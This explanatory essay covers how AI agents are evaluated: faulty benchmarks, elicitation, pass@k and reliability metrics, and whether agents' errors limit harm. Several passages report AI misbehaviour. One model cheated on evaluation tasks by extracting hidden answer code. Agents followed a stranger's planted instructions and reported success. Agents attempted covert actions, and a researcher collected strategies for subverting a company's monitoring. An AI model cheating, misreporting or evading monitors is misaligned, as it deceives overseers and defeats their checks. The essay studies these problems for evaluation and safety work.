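Sometimes an agent fails through no fault of its own, because the task or the marking is impossible to satisfy. METR found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. The evaluation's main result was the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

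METR called this correction "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. It also found that the same correction raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by a similar amount, about 28%. The faulty tasks therefore made both models look weaker than they were, but did not distort the comparison between them.

The faults can be much more common than that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a widely used set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

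OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow, such as one that required a function named `get_annotation`. That name did not appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad. In one problem, the original fix had corrected three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.

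The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time was failing 19%. The faulty problems and the failed ones won't match exactly, but many of the best model's remaining failures probably weren't evidence of inability. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that had already given a model trouble, and the share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably much lower.

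Benchmarks can also produce spurious successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had already learned of the option from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so all of them had been trained on some of the benchmark's material.

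OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. Some tests rejected good solutions, and others were so weak that they accepted incomplete ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

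The best model had scored 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. An evaluator who investigates only the failures will correct the errors that lowered the score but miss those that raised it.

METR recommends checking successes too, but under a stricter rule, because a developer could explain away a worrying result by calling it spurious. The evaluator may alter a task and run it again only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than before. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages that match a published answer, and not just an unexpectedly high score.

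### Supplying the missing step

Even with a sound test, a transcript may contain several mistakes, and reading it won't always show which one mattered. Hu, Potetz and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied this problem experimentally in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), using a method they call causal task decomposition. They divided complicated questions about images and videos into smaller ones and recorded which answers depended on which others. A step's prerequisites are the smaller answers it depends on.

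The researchers then tested each step in three ways. The model received no help, or the correct answers to the prerequisites, or wrong answers to them. If correct prerequisites lead to success, the trouble lay earlier in the task. If the model still fails, it probably has difficulty with the step itself. With U for accuracy without help and C for accuracy with correct prerequisites, the share of errors that the help removes is

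(C − U) / (1 − U)

The table gives averages over 12 models. The last column is calculated from the other two, except for the reasoning figure, which the researchers calculated from unrounded scores.

| Type of step | No help | Correct prerequisites | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 72% | 54% |

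The models appeared worst at reasoning when they had no help, but when given correct prerequisites they did better at reasoning than at spatial or temporal steps. Many of their apparent reasoning failures had therefore begun as failures to see or locate something.

When researchers gave a model the single most useful intermediate answer, it gained 84% of the benefit of having them all, but that answer was rarely the one the model got wrong most often. In one task, supplying one intermediate answer raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, though the model found a different one harder. Someone who reads a failed run and blames the most obvious error could easily be wrong.

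Earlier mistakes probably caused fewer than 54% of the reasoning errors. Ten of the 12 models improved at reasoning steps even when they were given wrong answers to the prerequisite steps, so some of the benefit of correct answers must come from something other than true information, perhaps from seeing the problem laid out in stages. The correct answers were also the only ones that came with helpful markings on the image, where these applied.

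Hu and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures, but the idea also applies to agents. In the server example, the evaluator could tell the agent how the two programs depend on each other and run the task again. If the repair then succeeds, the agent can fix the server once it knows the dependency but cannot work out the dependency on its own.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ran a similar experiment with programming and database tasks. They removed or muddled several necessary facts in each task and let the agent question a simulated colleague who knew them. Four leading models solved 67 to 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts from the start, but 1 to 39% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. The researchers chose tasks that strong models could usually do with the facts and almost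 never without them, which accounts for part of the difference. The experiment still shows that the models failed at finding out what was missing, since they could do the rest.

The score with full information is the relevant one for misuse, because a person can supply missing facts, but it overstates what an agent can do alone. Models may not stay weak at noticing missing information. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, it also completed more tasks, including in a domain it had not been trained on.

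### How much elicitation is enough

An untried set-up might work even after many others have failed, so METR uses the more practical standard of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. The evaluator doesn't have to rule out that somebody who tried a hundred ideas would get lucky with one. METR suggests checking whether the standard was met by letting another team try afterwards.

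METR's test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 did not meet that standard. METR had access to early versions for about ten days. A little work on the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when time ran out. The scores therefore showed only what o1 had managed in the time available, and METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

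When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year later, it had more ways to check whether it was underestimating the model. It allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that budgets above 5 million made only a modest difference. It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do considerably worse than METR's, although the two didn't run on exactly the same tasks. It also asked OpenAI for written assurances, including one that OpenAI had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. This helps with the problem that undermined the o1 test, since a developer has worked with its model for much longer than any outside evaluator. But METR did not independently verify them, so the conclusion depends on OpenAI's honesty and thoroughness.

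METR still had only two weeks for the evaluation, and near the end OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test. METR collected its main results on 12 November, after the warning, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

Evaluators disagree about how much a better scaffold can add. In a February 2026 note, a METR researcher compared METR's standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product gave a longer time horizon for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, however, found that scaffolding has a large effect on performance. They measured the effect against one particular scaffold and note that a different baseline would have changed the results. Both findings could be right if moving from a poor scaffold to a decent one helps a great deal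 and further refinement helps little. But two models provide little evidence for this, and the next model may need a different kind of scaffold.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a more formal approach. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for researchers, who set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep practice data out of the test, and fix egregious failures. They also report the attempts that did not help, which makes it easier to judge whether the work was thorough. AISI still calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have, so researchers who stop early can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

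Evaluators can have good access to a model and still not get a usable number. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning, OpenAI's guide to setting up its scaffold, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The problem this time was that the model succeeded at some tasks by cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

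The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. None of these is safe to use as an upper limit, because a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

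## Measuring capability and reliability from repeated runs

An agent may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, even after the evaluator has removed the avoidable faults. Evaluators usually report the average success rate, which is the same for an agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the rest as for one that completes every task half the time. These agents differ greatly in what they could achieve with several attempts and in how far anyone could rely on them. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to run each task several times and look at the results for each task separately.

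### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All k attempts succeed with probability

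pass^k = p^k

For any task that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero as the number of attempts, k, increases. Pass@k measures capability, and pass^k measures reliability.

Both formulas describe one task, so for a collection of tasks, the evaluator applies them to each task and averages the results. Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A always solves five and never solves the other five. Model B solves each task half the time.

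| | Average success rate | At least one of four attempts (pass@4) | All four attempts (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Retrying doesn't help Model A, but it lets Model B solve nearly every task. Applying the first formula to Model A's average of 50% would wrongly give 94%, the same as Model B's result.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to an application. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A simulated customer or employee supplied information when asked. A program then checked the company's records, so a message announcing a refund did not count unless the records showed the refund.

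Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, so it was dependable on a large group of tasks, like Model A. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 51.7% and looked more like Model B. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. A single attempt would be weak evidence of whether this model can do a task it failed or will repeat a success. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between attempts.

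### Estimating the rates from recorded runs

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate it. An evaluator who has recorded three successes in ten runs might put 30% into the first formula and get 76% for pass@4. On average, this method underestimates pass@4. The formula flattens out as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

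The standard estimate considers every group of four that the evaluator could pick from the ten recorded runs. There are 210 such groups, and 35 of them contain only failures. The other 175 contain at least one success, which gives 83%. With n runs, c successes, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Similarly, the estimate of pass^k is the fraction of groups that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With only three successes, every group of four includes at least one failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is zero. The estimate of pass^2 is 3 groups out of 45, or 7%.

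The score also depends on how long each attempt may last. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore writes the measure as PASS@(k,T), where T is the maximum number of rounds in which the agent may act and see the outcome. A score of zero with T = 5 may mean only that the task takes more than five rounds.

### Changing one without the other

Training can raise a model's average success rate without extending what it can do. Suppose a model solves one task 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average rises from 32.5% to 45%. But with a hundred attempts at each task, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

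Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for this pattern in small models trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems. They sampled 256 answers to each question before and after training. Of the questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly 65 to 128 times before training, it answered 83% correctly more than 128 times afterward. It hardly improved on questions it had rarely or never solved. They attribute this to the training method, which compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers are wrong, the question has no effect on the model, so most of the changes to the model come from easier questions.

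They also report that 17% of the questions with one to four correct answers dropped to zero, which they take as a sign that the model sacrificed hard questions. This evidence is weak, because a model that answers a question correctly once in 256 attempts on average would get no correct answers in 37% of repeated sets of 256 attempts, even without any training. There is stronger evidence that the model failed to improve on the hardest questions than that it got worse on them.

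Reliability can also improve while capability stays almost the same. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) added short instructions and blocked certain actions at points where agents had previously gone wrong, without changing the models themselves. On 87 command-line tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in both of two attempts rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, an increase of eight tasks. The number it solved at least once changed by only one. Agarwal and Jain work for Failproof AI, and two attempts per task is very few, but the result fits the idea that the model could already do the eight tasks.

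*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes a general case for reading failures this way. It examines 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed. The model and task are the same within each pair, so neither a weak model nor a hard task can explain why its runs differ. The argument works only if the successes exceed what guessing would produce, because an agent that guesses between two settings will also succeed half the time.

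### The floor and the ceiling

An agent's average score may also fall because its surroundings have changed. The evaluator then needs to know whether the agent can no longer do some tasks or merely does them less consistently. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt (the floor) and the share it solves at least once (the ceiling). A lower ceiling indicates lost capability, and a wider gap between floor and ceiling indicates lost reliability.

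In their worked example, an agent attempts each of ten tasks four times. Under the original conditions, it solves nine tasks every time and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90%. When the conditions change, the average falls to 60%, which can happen in several ways.

| Results on the ten tasks | Floor | Average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions: nine every time, one never | 90% | 90% | 90% |
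| Six every time, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine on two or three attempts out of four, one never | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Three every time, five sometimes, two never | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Lia and Dipta used the method on 618 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps. They compared a clean version of each task with a version containing up to four hazards. The possible hazards were a message in which someone else requested a change to the task, an instruction planted in a record, a text with a request to alter something in an app the task didn't involve, and an error that left it unclear whether a payment or other change had gone through.

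Thirteen models made four attempts at each version. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 92.5% to 29.5%. Its ceiling fell from 96% to 44%, and the gap between its floor and ceiling widened from 9 to 27 points, so by this measure it lost both capability and reliability. For Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, the weakest of the 13, the gap narrowed from 57 to 31 points. This was not an improvement, because the gap narrowed when its ceiling halved, from 65% to about 32%, while its floor was already too low to fall much further.

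A ceiling based on four attempts is only a rough guide to capability. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all four attempts 41% of the time, so some of the apparent loss of capability may be a loss of reliability. The hazards also changed what the agents chose to do. In the versions where the only hazard was another person's message, Sol acted on the message and reported success in 68.5% of the runs where it read the message. An agent that sets the password a friend suggested instead of the one the user picked has misjudged whose instructions to follow, but it was still capable of setting the right password.

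### What ten or a hundred runs can prove

Inability claims often rest on a count of zero. If an agent's true success rate is p, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all n independent runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is close to 3/n for large n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. An agent with a success rate above the bound would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such sets of n runs.

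| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with an agent that succeeds one time in four. After a hundred failures, the success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate another hundred attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out a success by someone who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did. Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures, and few evaluators can complete that many runs when each lasts hours.

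Researchers still have to decide how many failures count as inability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a problem as beyond a model after 128 failed attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the model's success rate. The same paper shows that a model can fail this test even though it can do every step of the task. A model that gets each of five necessary steps right 30% of the time will complete all five about 0.24% of the time, if the steps are independent. It would then have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. If training raised its success on each step to 70%, it would complete the whole task 17% of the time.

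When the runs cover different tasks, the bound applies to the average success rate across them. A hundred failures on a hundred different tasks limit that average to about 3%, but the agent might still solve four of the tasks half the time and have been unlucky on all four. Repeating each task makes it less likely that we miss tasks the agent can sometimes solve. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks that called for a change of course. Those 54 failures put its average on such tasks below about 5%. On 48 tasks where the right decision was to go ahead, it succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. Its failures on these 48 tasks were partly a matter of reliability, but it showed no sign of being able to do the 18 that called for a change of course.

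Small counts also give imprecise estimates when an agent does succeed. AISI tests agents on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and reported 3 completed attacks in 10 runs, then later 6 in 10. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If the underlying rate had been the same both times, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. But even three successes are strong evidence of capability, since an agent is very unlikely to complete a network attack by luck.

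### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, each succeeding with probability p. Suppose an agent breaks into 10% of the networks it tries. If its attempts are independent, twenty of them succeed at least once 88% of the time. But if one network in ten has a flaw that the agent always finds, and the other nine have nothing it can use, twenty attempts on a single network succeed at least once only 10% of the time. Against twenty different networks the figure is 88% again, so the chance of a break-in depends on the attacker's choice of targets as well as the number of attempts.

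Copies of a model can fail for the same reason. If three agents check a payment and each misses 10% of errors, all three would miss the same error 0.1% of the time if they failed independently, but three copies of one model might all miss it 10% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warns against multiplying their individual reliabilities.

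An evaluator can also make attempts dependent on each other by accident. If one attempt leaves a changed database behind, the next agent may find half the work done, or the records too damaged to use. To prevent this, Li and colleagues restored the original records and opened a separate session for every attempt. Outside a test, an agent that keeps notes on a failed attack may do better next time, so the simple formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate is too high if a defender notices the first attempt and fixes the vulnerability.

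These problems limit how well a result generalizes to other conditions. Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They add that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after the model, its tools or its instructions change.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions measures only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four dimensions of reliability, drawing on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries judge their systems. It tests these dimensions with twelve measurements.

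| Dimension | Question | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when small things change? | Reworded instructions, altered data formats, and faults injected with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it has succeeded? | The agent's own rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
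| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the results? | A language model's review of the transcripts |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The GAIA benchmark supplied 165 general tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

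The researchers measured consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time, as (2p − 1)² averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. They deliberately left accuracy out of this measure, so an agent that never succeeds counts as perfectly consistent. For robustness, they divided the success rate under changed conditions by the normal success rate and capped the ratio at 1. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

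Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months the models span, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service, which τ-bench tests, is easier to do consistently because it allows fewer actions, though they don't rule out other causes. The pattern was much the same for all three companies' models.

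Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers had set the randomness in text generation to zero wherever the models allowed it, and they attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changing server loads.

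Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different search. An evaluator who tests only one wording may therefore mistake sensitivity to that wording for a lack of ability.

Newer models gave confidence estimates closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, those estimates were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some recent models they were worse. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer may be right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

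Small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that large models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between runs. Another reason may be how the formula scores consistency. A model that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it half the time has gained a capability, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. Consistency can therefore improve slowly while the range of tasks models can solve at least once grows quickly, and that growth may matter more to someone judging danger.

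The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks. Each benchmark used one scaffold, and another might produce different results. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and its judgments may be unreliable. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks. They also say that removing randomness from text generation may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

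The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scales used. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They accept that reliability might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, but they think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current methods are on course to reach it. The post reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but the researchers have since corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of the study calculated that measure, so the range may be out of date.

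### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of many different lengths. The agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The usual horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and a stricter one uses 80%. Task length is the time a person would need, and the agent may need much less or more.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The same model looks capable of an afternoon's work by one standard and of half an hour's by the other. The curve has the form

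P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. The two published figures imply that b is about 0.58, which is a gentle slope. On that slope, the chance of success reaches 95% only for tasks of about two minutes, and it is still 20% for tasks of about 52 hours. METR did not measure either of these figures, and a curve is an unsafe guide beyond the tasks used to fit it. But they show why a 50% horizon shouldn't be read as the longest task a model can do. Occasional success may extend much further, and dependable success may stop much earlier.

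An evaluator also can't tell Model A from Model B by horizon alone. An 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could mean that the agent solves each task in four out of five attempts, or that it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying would help only in the first case. The evaluator needs the results of repeated attempts at each task to find out which is true.

The scoring of individual runs can affect the horizon even more than the choice between 50% and 80%. The 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of about 11, while METR's lowest and highest estimates of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24 or more. The lowest estimate counts cheating as failure, so it reflects how often the model produced a legitimate solution. The highest counts cheating as success, so it reflects how often the model obtained a passing result by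 any means.

METR left the cheating runs out of its middle estimate. That would be reasonable if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, leaving out those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look more capable. METR can't tell from the recorded scores whether the model did this, so it would need to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again.

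## When unreliability prevents harm and when it does not

Whether an agent's mistakes would stop it from doing harm depends on the consequences of each mistake. In one case from CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), biologists used AI models to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them. Only 16 worked. A failure rate of about 95% was tolerable because a laboratory test showed which designs worked, and a bad design did not spoil the others. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in defusing bombs, where one mistake can be fatal.

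How much an agent's errors protect against harm depends largely on five factors: the number of steps in the task, whether the agent can retry a failed step, whether it can tell that the step failed, whether one mistake can end the attempt, and how many copies of the agent are trying.

### Long tasks and second chances

If a task has n necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a twenty-step task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). This calculation is the basis for the argument that an agent that makes mistakes on simple steps will make one somewhere in a long attack.

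Now suppose the agent is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt, but can retry each failed step once. It gets stuck only if it fails the same step twice, so it gets past each step with probability 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and past all twenty with probability 0.9975^20 ≈ 95%.

| Steps, each with a 95% chance | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |
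| 100 | 0.6% | 78% | 99% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 8% | 88% |

The length of a task is therefore a strong protection only when the agent can't go back and try again.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, that a failed step changes nothing, and that the agent always notices a failure. All three can be wrong. An agent that lacks the knowledge for one of the twenty steps will fail that step however often it tries, so its overall chance of success is zero.

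Unnoticed failures also make retries much less useful. Suppose the agent notices only half of its failed steps and carries on past the others. One retry per step then gives it a 59% chance of completing all twenty steps correctly, instead of 95%. Unlimited retries would add less than one percentage point, because the agent never repeats a step that it believes it has finished. Software often, but not always, gives quick feedback, since a program either runs or crashes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that research work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

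### Mistakes that end the attempt

Someone who guesses at a four-digit PIN is wrong 9,999 times in 10,000, but with unlimited guesses they would eventually get the money. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses cuts their chance to 0.03%, although they guess no worse than before.

Agents usually fall between these extremes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends the whole effort irrecoverably with probability d, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. Let E be the probability that it succeeds eventually. Either the first attempt succeeds, or, with probability 1 − s − d, the agent is back where it started and still has the chance E. So

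E = s + (1 − s − d) × E, which gives E = s / (s + d)

When s = 5%, the agent eventually succeeds 83% of the time if d = 1%, but only 20% of the time if d = 20%. In both cases 95% of its attempts fail, so an evaluator who reported only the failure rate would miss this difference.

The chance of eventual success depends on the ratio of s to d. An agent with s = 0.5% and d = 0.1% also has an 83% chance, although it needs about 167 attempts on average to reach an outcome, compared with 17 for the agent with s = 5% and d = 1%. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts and fails irrecoverably on the other 40% has only a 60% chance of eventual success, even though it fails far less often per attempt than the agent that fails 95% of the time.

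The formula assumes that s and d stay constant and that the agent never runs out of time or money. If the agent can make only ten attempts, its chance of success falls from 83% to 38%. With fifty attempts, it is 80%. As with pass@k, the true chance is higher if the agent learns from its failures, and lower if the defender learns from them.

### More copies

Running more copies helps the agent if one copy's failure doesn't affect the others, as might be the case when ten copies attack ten unconnected companies. If each copy has the 20% chance of success from the second example, at least one will succeed 89% of the time.

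Now suppose that all ten copies attack one company, which shuts them all down after the first serious mistake. If the copies take turns, the formula applies to the whole group. The chance of success is still 20%, and the extra copies only make the attack succeed or fail sooner.

Using more copies of a model can make a harm less likely to succeed if it requires staying hidden. If each copy independently has a 1% chance per day of making a mistake that exposes the whole group, one copy has a 74% chance of staying hidden for thirty days, but ten copies have a 5% chance. Copies of the same model tend to fail together, which reduces both the benefit of adding copies and the added risk of exposure.

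### Which harms errors protect against

The table applies these properties to four kinds of harm. The last column is a judgment about agents of 2026, and particular cases may differ.

| Harm | Can the agent retry? | Can it see whether a step worked? | Can one mistake end it? | Protection from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into one of many poorly defended systems | Usually, at little cost | Usually | Rarely, if nobody is watching | Little |
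| Making a biological weapon | Slowly, using up materials | Only after laboratory work | Sometimes | Some, added to physical barriers |
| Staying hidden in a company for weeks | Not after discovery | Rarely | Yes | Considerable |
| Damaging records by accident | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | None |

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, says computer attacks come first because the whole operation takes place online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. AISI's agent completed 3 attacks in 10 on a practice network. At that rate, an agent has a 51% chance of completing at least one attack in two independent attempts.

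In biology, a model can advise on laboratory work but can't provide the materials or do the experiments. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed multi-stage work. The nearly 300 virus designs, of which 16 succeeded, came from expert researchers with specially trained models and a laboratory. Even a model that made no mistakes could not supply enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon, so the model's errors do not provide most of the protection there.

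The everyday argument reverses for accidental damage, where a less reliable agent would be more dangerous because its mistakes cause the harm. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.5 committed rule violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. At 6% per task, an agent is more likely than not to commit at least one such violation in twelve tasks.

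### How METR reasoned from agents' mistakes

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is a careful example of using agents' errors to judge how dangerous the agents are. METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents.

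The evidence on capability in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also considered the companies' own experience with agents, public information about how models perform in real use, and the absence of some evidence it might have expected to see.

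Agents did best where they could easily check their progress, as in finding software vulnerabilities, making programs faster, or rebuilding existing ones. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The MirrorCode benchmark, for example, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The agent can run its own version after each change, find what is still wrong and try again, so an occasional bad step sets it back only a little.

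Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth, and anticipating what an opponent would do. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes the full METR report, which describes agents as "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky". Hill-climbing means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback, and keeping what works. It is difficult when the agent can't see whether it is making progress, and risky when a failed attempt may have serious consequences.

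When agents attempted covert actions, they made obvious mistakes. They disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands more conspicuous, and they gave incoherent justifications. They were also bad at choosing a plan. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its defences and collected 32 strategies for subverting its monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models were hardly better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

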